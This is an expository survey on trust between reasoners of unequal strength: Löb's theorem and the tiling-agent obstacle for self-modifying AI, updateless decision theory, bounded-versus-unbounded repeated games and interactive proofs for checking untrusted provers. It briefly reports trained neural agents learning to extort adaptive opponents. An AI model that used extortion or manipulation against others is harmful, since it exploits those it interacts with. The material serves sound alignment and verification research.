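| Trustor's theory | Each finite part of PA | PA | PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | All theorems true | Cannot prove consistent | Cannot prove consistent |
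| PA+1 | All theorems true | Consistent; universal theorems true | Cannot prove consistent |
| PA+2 | All theorems true | Consistent; universal theorems true | Consistent; universal theorems true |

PA cannot prove that PA+1 is consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons in PA can still use a stronger agent's work when it sees the proof. Any PA+1 proof of φ can be rewritten as a PA proof of "if PA is consistent, then φ", so the weaker agent learns exactly which extra assumption it would have to accept. It cannot do this rewriting for proofs that it won't see.

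A weaker agent might also accept the assumption without a proof. Halbach examines the thesis that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its soundness, although the soundness does not follow from the theory's axioms. Accepting the soundness of PA gives a stronger theory, whose soundness one should then accept as well, and so on. A weak reasoner could reach stronger theories this way, but the starting theory may be a bad one. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom. An agent that made such additions automatically would then prove everything. Halbach concludes that, if the thesis is right, one should check the consistency of the whole series of theories that grows out of the first, not just the first.

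### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied these limits to agents that build other agents. They wanted a design for an agent that would approve building highly similar successors with similar goals, which would in turn approve successors of their own. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this work in the 2015 MIRI report under a broader name, Vingean reflection, which covers any reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner, including an agent's reasoning about its own future thoughts. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot predict those thoughts, but it would not continue if it expected them to aim at losing.

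Suppose an agent performs an action only if it proves in theory T that the action is safe. Building a successor is itself an action. The successor follows the same rule with a theory T′, and the agent reasons as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will perform an action only if T′ proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
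3. Getting from the first statement to the second requires the principle "if T′ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".

If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem allows the third step only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out when the successor is smarter. The same problem arises if T′ is stronger than T. The agent can therefore approve the successor in general only if T′ is weaker than T, a limit called the Löbian obstacle.

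Löb's theorem helped two FairBots cooperate because proving that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas proving that an action is safe does not make it safe.

For example, three generations of a program might control a simulated reactor, where "safe" means that the temperature never exceeds a limit. This is a universal claim, so a parent only has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent. The first program uses PA+2. It can prove that PA+1 is consistent, so it approves a second program that uses PA+1. The second approves a third that uses PA. The third cannot approve a fourth that uses PA. It could approve one that uses a finite part of PA, but that program's successor would need an even weaker theory.

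Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the line of successors. An agent whose theory contains all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on could approve a successor at any of these levels, but it would have to choose a particular one. If it chose PA+1,000,000, the line would reach PA after a million more generations. Logicians extend the series beyond all the finite levels by numbering the theories with infinite ordinals, but a descending sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so the line would still end.

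The lost axioms can also matter in practice. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually. PA can prove this for trees of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. A theory with uniform reflection for PA can prove the general statement, because PA proves that PA has a proof for each height. If an agent that used this theory built a successor that used only PA, the successor could not prove the general statement that its parent had proved.

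### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

An agent could loosen its condition for acting so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The agent could then accept its successor's proofs of acceptability without a reflection principle, but T would also prove that every action is acceptable, including the harmful ones. This follows from Löb's theorem, because the definition lets T prove, for every action, that if T proves the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable.

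Another idea is an endless sequence of theories T0, T1, T2, ..., each with a reflection principle for the next. Every agent could then approve its successor without the theories getting weaker. But T0 can prove that any proof in T0 becomes a proof in T1 if every index is raised by one. So if T0 proved a contradiction, T1 would prove one too, and T0 has an axiom that rules out a contradiction in T1. T0 therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

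Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by attaching a condition to each axiom. The theory T*n* has reflection for the next theory only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. Each theory can check this condition for its own number by a finite calculation, so each can use its axiom. None can prove that the condition holds for every number, since that would prove ZF consistent. The argument about raising the index numbers therefore no longer works. Every agent in the sequence keeps all the axioms of PA.

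The drawback is that T0 proves ZF inconsistent. T0 plus the axiom that the condition always holds could again prove its own consistency, so that axiom must contradict T0. T0 therefore proves that the condition fails for some number. Mathematicians generally believe that ZF is consistent, so T0 proves something false. An opponent that searches ZF for a contradiction could therefore exploit a FairBot that uses T0, just as in the earlier example with PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

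Fallenstein proposed a different construction, called parametric polymorphism. All the agents use one theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. One axiom lets the theory accept its own proofs when κ is greater than zero, after replacing κ in their conclusions with κ−1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ−1 steps. The theory is consistent because the axiom has no effect when κ is zero, and if the theory works with one value of κ, it also works with the next. People outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like, but the agent cannot prove that κ is large, and it is unclear what κ should mean to an agent that acts on the theory. The agent also has to state its goals in terms of a limited number of steps.

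A theory that accepts too much leads to the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares discuss, so these restrictions are less artificial than they look. An agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It can press the button now or build a successor with the same task and the same theory. The successor will take an action only if it proves that someone will then eventually press the button. If the theory accepts its own proofs, the agent can conclude that building the successor will get the button pressed, so it does that instead of pressing the button itself. Every successor does the same, so no one ever presses the button. A finite sequence of weaker and weaker theories avoids the paradox because the last agent has no successor to pass the task to.

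Agents in a line that all use PA can sometimes trust each other without any of these devices, but this can depend on details as small as the order in which they consider their options. Suppose each agent can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for −10, or continue for a small gain plus whatever the next agent gets. Each goes through a list of actions and payoffs and takes the first action for which PA proves the listed payoff. If every list begins with continuing and a low enough payoff, a Löbian argument like FairBot's shows that all the agents continue. Suppose instead that the next agent's list begins with exploding for a payoff above −10. PA cannot prove this false payoff, so the next agent won't explode. But PA would prove it if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The present agent therefore cannot prove that continuing is safe, and it quits if its list includes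 a suitable payoff for quitting.

A more practical approach keeps one small proof checker fixed and allows changes to everything else. A language model, or any other proposer, submits each change with a proof that the change preserves the required properties. The checker needs no reflection principle because it checks every proof, and it can be far weaker than the proposer. Someone must still state the required properties formally, and the system cannot replace its checker with one based on stronger axioms.

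### Whether probabilities avoid the obstacle

Real agents mostly act on probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof relies on the fact that when a theory proves φ, it also proves that it proves φ. A system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities cannot know those probabilities quite so exactly. If it gives φ a probability of at least 90%, it can be certain only that this probability is above some number slightly below 90%. That gap can be arbitrarily small but not zero, and it blocks the proof.

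A counterexample shows that the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false, not just that its usual proof fails. Suppose the system is practically certain that 0 = 1 is false, and knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 90%. Since an implication with a false condition is true, it can also prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1". The theorem would then let the system prove 0 = 1, which it can also refute.

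This removes an argument against self-trust but does not show that any agent achieves it. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented a new approach to the problem, a system by Paul Christiano that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. No practical computer could run that system. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox also arises in one model of self-referential reasoning under uncertainty, so probabilities do not automatically protect an agent from excessive trust.

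### Theorems about updateless agents

Demski and colleagues wanted a positive result for agents that maximize expected utility. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would face.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) differs from ordinary decision theories in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses because paying is now a pure loss. Its earlier self would therefore want to modify it, even though neither self is the better reasoner. A UDT agent pays, so its earlier self doesn't have this reason to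 distrust it.

The simplest of Demski and colleagues' theorems concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior, so the world may not reward or punish the agent for self-modification itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then a policy without it that produces the same behavior and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in one calculation, and no decision maker has to rely on another whose choices it doesn't know.

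UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is closer to how a real agent works, but its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets $5. Such an agent would have a reason to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

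A further theorem excludes these cases by assuming policy coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each single action from that policy must also look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Under this assumption and policy fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the result depends mostly on policy coordination, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

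Their most detailed theorem derives trust from what the agent knows about its decision rule. It allows only self-modifications that fix one response to one observation and trigger no others. The agent knows that its other self will apply the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which action the rule will select. The proof compares fixing the other self's response with leaving it alone:

1. By a finer-grained fairness assumption, fixing a response is worth exactly as much as the same outward action would be if the other self were going to respond in that way anyway.
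2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and a response by the other self.
3. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least this well if its other self picks its part of the best combination, whatever that part turns out to be.
4. By an assumption of action coordination, the other self picks the same response when it considers only its own choice.
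5. The agent knows that the other self chooses by this rule, so it expects to do at least as well by leaving it alone.

Demski and colleagues criticize the third step most sharply. It assumes that the agent either knows how good its other self's action will be or overestimates it, though the agent need not know which action that will be. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They also consider the limits on self-modification severe, and expect some to remain even in more realistic theorems about learning agents, because an agent cannot learn from finite experience how good a permanent change is. All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent could still do so.

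### Whether the trustee can be smarter

In these theorems, the trustee applies the same decision rule as the trustor, with the same goals and the same initial probabilities. It may have seen something the trustor hasn't, but it doesn't reason any better. If a smarter trustee chose by its own better probabilities, the last step of the proof would fail, because the trustor could no longer equate the trustee's choice with the one that looks best by the trustor's probabilities. The trustor would need a separate reason to expect better decisions from the trustee's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues define this kind of deference, but the theorems neither assume nor prove it.

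The older results about formal proofs are more informative about a smarter trustee, as long as it has more computing power and not stronger axioms. An agent that uses PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA and runs a million times faster. The successor may find proofs that its parent would never have time to find, but the parent can still prove in advance, without predicting any of the successor's actions, that every universal safety claim the successor proves will be true. The Löbian obstacle applies when the successor's axioms are at least as strong as its parent's.

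Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to get a similar result for agents that act on probabilities. The trustee could then be a later self whose probabilities are better because it has thought for longer. But UDT makes this difficult because it judges actions by the agent's initial probabilities. A logical inductor that has barely begun to compute can assign almost any probabilities, so the later, better reasoner would be bound by commitments based on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

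As a remedy, they propose that a UDT agent should use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own further thinking this way too, but they do not yet know how to define an "observation" when the new information comes from computing. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine UDT with logical induction did not produce a tiling theorem. The 2025 paper conjectures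 that additional conditions would make one possible, but predicts that even that theorem would be "woefully unrealistic".

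## Repeated games between a bounded and an unbounded player

The agents described so far rely on proofs about each other. Players that meet repeatedly can also learn from each other's past moves and reward cooperation or punish defection without proving anything. Game theorists study repeated games between a player that can carry out any strategy and one that can carry out only simple ones.

### Finite automata as bounded players

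A common model of the weaker player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move in that round determines the next state. Reasoning strength here means computing ability, measured by the number of states. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states. A strategy that cooperates for exactly 1,000 rounds and then defects needs 1,001, because the machine has to count the rounds.

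*Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) identifies bounded recall as the other common model, in which a player's move depends only on the last few rounds. A strategy can be simple in one model but not in the other. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) describes a player that punishes a first-round defection forever but forgives any later one as soon as the opponent cooperates again. An automaton needs only three states to play this way, but no fixed amount of recall is enough, because the player must always remember the first round.

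The examples below use the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when one player exploits the other, 5 for the exploiter and 0 for the exploited. Unless stated otherwise, the game never ends and each player cares only about its long-run average payoff per round.

### How a weak player can blackmail a strong one

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) considers repeated games in which an unbounded player's opponent must use a connected automaton, meaning one that the unbounded player's moves can take from any state to any other. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy against every such automaton.

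One way to build such a strategy is to guess that the automaton has one state, then at most two, then at most three, and so on. After each guess, the player experiments for long enough to identify any connected automaton of that size. It then plays the best reply to the automaton it has identified, for so long that the experiments barely affect its average payoff. Eventually the guess is large enough to cover the automaton's actual size. The experiments do no lasting harm, because the player can always bring a connected automaton back to the states that give the highest payoffs.

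A dominant strategy also makes the strong player predictable. The weak player knows that whatever automaton it chooses, the strong player will eventually play a best reply to it. It can therefore choose an automaton whose best reply favors the weak player, a tactic Gilboa and Samet call blackmail.

Suppose the weak player chooses the following automaton, which starts in state 1:

| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
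|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the automaton alternates between cooperating and defecting. If the opponent ever defects, the automaton defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row.

To find the strong player's best reply, it is enough to check the cycles that visit no state twice. Any long sequence of play breaks up into such cycles, apart from a few leftover rounds, so its average cannot exceed that of the best cycle. There are six:

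| States in the cycle | Strong player's moves | Strong player's payoffs | Strong player's average | Weak player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | C, C | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | D, C, C, C | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | C, D, C, C, C | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 3, 4 | C, D | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 5 | C, C, D | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

The strong player does best by always cooperating, even though the automaton defects against it every second round. The strong player then averages 1.5 a round and the weak player averages 4. If two cooperative moves were enough to end the punishment, the strong player could do better by defecting in state 1, because its payoffs would be 5, 0 and 0, an average of 1.67.

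With a larger automaton, the weak player could extract a little more by cooperating less often. If it cooperates in a fraction *p* of the rounds, an opponent that always cooperates averages 3*p* and the weak player averages 5 − 2*p*. The opponent can get 1 by always defecting, so *p* has to be above 1/3, which keeps the weak player's average below 4.33.

The same predictability can benefit both players. Against tit-for-tat, the strong player averages 3 if it always cooperates, 2.5 if it alternates and 1 if it always defects. It therefore cooperates, and both players get 3. The strong player chooses whatever earns it the highest average against both tit-for-tat and the five-state automaton, so whether the result is fair depends on which machine the weak player chooses.

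Blackmail fails against an opponent that can't adapt. If two copies of the five-state automaton play each other, both cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. Each then enters state 3, where it defects until the other cooperates. Neither ever does, so both average a payoff of 1.

### Vengeful opponents and the cost of learning

Gilboa and Samet's theorem requires connected automata because experimenting against other automata can permanently lower a player's payoff. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call a strategy vengeful if it may punish a player forever for something the player did early in the game. For example, a two-state automaton could cooperate until its opponent defects once and then always defect. Until that defection, it behaves exactly like an automaton that always cooperates. No strategy is best against both,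 because a player that defects to tell them apart gets only 1 a round from the vengeful automaton instead of 3, while a player that never defects gets 3 a round from the unconditional cooperator instead of 5.

Fortnow and Whang deal with this by comparing a strategy only with others that make the same moves during some finite opening stretch, so mistakes made while learning don't count against it. By this standard, the unbounded player again has a strategy that is best against every finite automaton, connected or not. But a player also meets the standard if it provokes permanent punishment and then defects forever, even though it would have done better never to provoke its opponent.

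Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent plays one particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. A lock with 31 states can require a sequence of 30 moves. For any strategy the strong player uses, some lock of this size stays closed for the first 2³⁰ rounds, more than a billion. The dominant strategy eventually opens the lock because it is a connected automaton, but that doesn't help a player whose game ends sooner.

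The strong player does worse if its opponent can run ordinary programs instead of finite automata. Fortnow and Whang construct an opponent that runs in polynomial time, so its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds played. It goes through a list of all programs and checks whether each would have produced a move that the strong player made earlier. When it finds a match within its step limit, it defects for a long stretch. Any player that is itself a program is therefore punished repeatedly, however much computing power it has. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, such a player averages at most 2.5, while a strategy that no program can compute would average 4.

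### Opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the bounded player cannot blackmail the unbounded one. Gilboa and Samet proved that in such a game the unbounded player can push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most the automaton's player could guarantee by always making the same move.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. A player that chooses at random in every round breaks even on average, but an automaton's moves are fixed once its player has selected it, so an opponent that learns the automaton can win every round. The opponent doesn't have to find a particular sequence of moves to unlock a better payoff, because it can win 1 against any move the automaton makes. Fortnow and Whang show that the opponent can start winning consistently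 within a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's number of states.

They also show that an unbounded player can beat every polynomial-time program at matching pennies. The player assumes its opponent is the first program on a list of all such programs, and moves to the next program whenever it loses a round. Once it reaches the right program, it never loses again.

These results assume that the strong player is unbounded. Ben-Porath asked how much larger the strong player's machine must be to give it an advantage when both players use automata. In the main theorem of his 1993 paper, the weak player's automaton has *n* states and the strong player's has *m*. As *n* grows, the strong player's advantage vanishes if log *m* becomes negligible compared with *n*. This condition holds whenever *m* is polynomial in *n*, such as *m* = *n*¹⁰.

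The weak player protects itself in matching pennies by choosing a random sequence of *n* moves before the game and repeating it forever. The argument has three steps:

1. Consider a block of *n* rounds. Once the strong player's automaton starts the block in some state, its moves depend only on the weak player's moves in that block.
2. The weak player chose those moves at random, so the chance that the strong player averages noticeably more than zero from any given starting state is exponentially small in *n*.
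3. The strong player's automaton has only *m* possible starting states. The chance that even one of them does well is at most *m* times that exponentially small number, which still approaches zero if *m* is a polynomial in *n*.

For example, suppose the weak player has 1,000 states and the strong player has a million. By a standard probability bound, the chance that the strong player can average 0.25 or more per round is below one in 30 million. The strong player has far too few states to store which of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences it is facing.

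An exponential advantage is enough to reverse this. Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that in matching pennies the strong player wins almost every round in the limit if *m* grows faster than 2ⁿ by any fixed exponential factor. His survey leaves open what happens between the two thresholds.

The prisoner's dilemma is different because punishing the opponent also lowers the strong player's own payoff. The strong player can hold the five-state automaton to an average of 1 by always defecting, but then it gets only 1 itself, compared with 1.5 if it complies. Extra computing power doesn't make the punishment harsher, since the weak player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, which takes a single state.

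Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, makes the same contrast with a model in which computation lowers a player's payoff. Two players each decide whether to factor a large number. A player that factors it gets 1. If only one does, the other gets 3, and if neither does, both lose 10. If one player's computer can't factor the number, the other player must do it, and the weak player gets 3. With a better computer, the weak player could instead get 1 in some equilibria (outcomes in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy), so it would have reason to refuse the better computer. Seeman proves that this cannot happen in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same total. In such a game, improving a player's payoffs for every combination of moves never lowers what it gets in equilibrium.

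### Dilemmas with a known last round

One player's limited reasoning can also make cooperation possible where two unbounded players would defect. If two unbounded players both know that a prisoner's dilemma lasts exactly 100 rounds, each should defect in round 100, because no one can punish it afterward. Since nothing in round 99 can change that, both should defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both should defect from the start.

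Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that the backward-induction argument for defection fails when the players' automata are limited in size. In a simple 100-round case, the strong player is unbounded and the weak player has fewer than 98 states. The weak player uses tit-for-tat, and the strong player cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last. If the weak player ever defects, the strong player defects from then on.

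The strong player gets 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 and has no better reply to the weak player's tit-for-tat. The weak player gets 297. It would get 298 by first defecting in round 98, or 300 by first defecting in round 99, but it can't count that far. If it defects earlier, it gets at most 296. So neither player can gain by changing its strategy, and they cooperate in 99 of the 100 rounds. The strong player knows when the game will end but has no reason to defect before the last round, because the weak player won't defect first.

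Neyman's theorem is much more general and applies even to automata with more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both automata have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium whose payoffs are within 1/*k* of full cooperation. When the automata are large enough to count the rounds, the players can use up the spare states on complicated patterns of moves that they have to remember. Neyman later showed, in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, that cooperation is still possible when only one of the two players is limited. But if both have more than a certain number of states, exponential in *T*, the usual argument applies again and both always defect.

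### Who adapts to whom

In Gilboa and Samet's model, the weak player benefits from choosing its automaton first and letting the strong player adapt. If the strong player could commit first, it could use the five-state automaton itself. The weak player's best reply would be to cooperate every time, which takes only one state. The strong player would then get a payoff of 4, and the weak player would get 1.5.

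Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, study a leader that commits to a machine and a follower that replies with one. They show that a leader that can record more of the game's history can identify a simpler follower's machine by brute force and exploit the follower, even though such a leader might seem open to exploitation itself.

A player who knows how its opponent learns can commit without announcing it. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (2021) considers opponents that expect others to keep playing each move as often as they have in the past, and that choose the best reply. It shows that a player who understands this rule can steer such opponents through its moves alone, and can earn more than it would by publicly committing to a single action.

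In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that adapting exposes trained agents to extortion as well. They first trained a small neural network to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly generated simple strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy and play the best reply within a single game. They then froze this network's weights and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt, and took the larger share of the payoff.

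Two such extortionists trained against each other ended up cooperating, unlike the two copies of the five-state automaton. Each still adapted during a game, so each pushed the other toward cooperation, and further training reinforced the change. Networks trained from the start against a mixture of simple strategies and other learning agents also came to cooperate. Networks that trained only against each other, or were told whom they faced, ended in mutual defection. The experiment covers one game and small networks of similar ability, so it supports the account of extortion more than any prediction about unequal players.

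A weak player may also face several opponents with different strategies. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that memory-one strategies, which remember only the previous round, do poorly in this setting and that strategies with longer memory can outperform them. They also found that the best memory-one reply is often not extortionate.

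Gilboa and Samet's model restricts how the weak player carries out its strategy but not how well it chooses one. Ben-Porath draws this distinction explicitly and suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who must act through limited devices. A player that also reasons poorly when choosing its automaton might never think of the five-state machine, or might make the punishment one round too short and lose the benefit.

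The strong player has to know that the weak player cannot change its machine. If the weak player could replace the machine once it stopped giving good payoffs, the strong player might do better to hold out. Seeman argues that players sometimes pretend to be less capable than they are to gain the bargaining power of someone who has no other choice.

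## How a weak checker can verify a strong prover

A weak reasoner that has to decide whether to believe a single answer can question the stronger reasoner, choosing its questions so that a liar will probably get one of them wrong. It can't reward and punish the stronger reasoner over many rounds, as a weak player in a repeated game can.

Complexity theorists call such a procedure an interactive proof. A strong party, the prover, tries to convince a weak party, the verifier, that a claim is true. They exchange messages, and the verifier, which may toss coins to choose its questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. Reasoning strength here means computing power. The verifier must finish in time polynomial in the claim's length, while the prover has unlimited time. The standard definition, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give it, has two conditions:

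- Completeness: if the claim is true, some way of answering makes the verifier accept every time.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no way of answering makes the verifier accept with more than a small probability δ.

Completeness is the strong party's guarantee, because it means that an honest prover can get a true claim past a verifier that could never have worked it out alone. Soundness is the weak party's guarantee, and it assumes nothing about the prover's motives. (The soundness of a theory is a different property.)

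*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) contrasts soundness with an AI model's average accuracy. Soundness limits the risk for each individual claim, even one the prover chose in order to deceive.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the dots of one produces the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabeling. To show that they are not, it has to rule out every relabeling, and for graphs with 100 dots there are about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. An interactive proof avoids the search:

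1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, relabels its dots at random and sends the result.
2. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier picked.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six dots, six lines and two lines at every dot, but relabeling the dots never joins the triangles, so the prover can always tell which graph it received. If the two graphs are isomorphic, the relabeled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It guesses correctly in all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

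The verifier only relabels graphs and remembers its coin tosses, so it never has to decide whether the graphs are isomorphic. The tosses must stay secret, because a prover that knew them would always answer correctly. A prover strong enough to predict the output of a poor random number generator could therefore fool a verifier that used one.

### The sum-check protocol

Many interactive proofs rely on a protocol for checking a sum that has too many terms for the verifier to add up. As a small example, let g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, and suppose the prover claims that the four possible values of g add up to 9. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

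1. The prover adds up g over y and leaves x open. It sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 1 + 8 = 9. It then sends a random number between 0 and 100, here 10. At X = 10 the polynomial equals 71, so the prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 71.
3. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 31Y + 20.
4. The verifier checks that 20 + 51 = 71 and picks another random number, here 5. At Y = 5 the polynomial equals 175, which is 74 modulo 101.
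5. The verifier calculates g(10, 5) itself. It gets 20 + 5 + 150 = 175, again 74, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 7X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so it has to send another polynomial, such as 8X + 1. This passes the first check, since 1 + 9 = 10. But at the random number 10 it equals 81, while the true polynomial equals 71, so the prover now has a new false claim to defend. It might send 41Y + 20, which passes the next check because 20 + 61 = 81. At Y = 5 this equals 225, or 23 modulo 101. The verifier calculates g(10, 5) = 74 and rejects.

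The liar goes undetected only if the false polynomial agrees with the true one at a randomly chosen number. Two different straight lines agree at most at one point, so the chance is at most 1/101 in each round and at most 2/101, just under 2%, overall. In general, if g has *v* variables, each raised to at most the power *d*, and the calculations are modulo a prime *p*, a liar succeeds with probability at most *vd*/*p*. With 100 variables, powers up to 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this is less than one in a thousand trillion. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 100 short messages and calculates g once.

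The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. A dishonest prover who knew that the next number was 10 could send 92X + 60. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 10 modulo 101, as the false claim requires, but its value at X = 10 is 71, which is correct, so the prover could answer truthfully from then on.

### Which claims have interactive proofs

In 1990 Adi Shamir, extending work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE, which settled how much an efficient verifier can check in this way. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the problem), however long it takes.

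A computer can determine whether White can force a win at chess within 60 moves using limited memory, because it can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory, although the whole search might outlast the universe. A weak player cannot predict the moves of a program like Deep Blue, but Shamir's theorem shows that there is a protocol by which a strong enough program could convince the weak player that it has a forced win.

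The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "a and b" becomes *ab*, and "not a" becomes 1 − *a*. A statement like "White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, ..." becomes a long expression of sums and products. The prover establishes its value round by round, much as in the sum-check protocol, with extra rounds to keep the exponents small. As before, the verifier tests the polynomials at numbers like 10 and 5, which don't represent any chess move or truth value.

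No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, because a computer with moderate memory and enough time could work out the prover's best replies and how often the verifier would accept them.

### Delegating a computation

Shamir's honest prover may need an impractically long time, so the theorem is of little direct use to someone who wants to delegate a computation to another computer. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a doubly efficient proof, in which the honest prover needs polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

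The protocol treats the computation as a circuit of simple operations arranged in layers. The prover makes a claim about the top layer, which holds the output. A version of sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer below, and the step repeats until the claim is about the input, which the verifier can read directly. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only slightly with the total number of operations. The verifier can therefore check a trillion operations quickly if they fit in a thousand layers, but not if each operation depends on the one before, because that takes a trillion layers.

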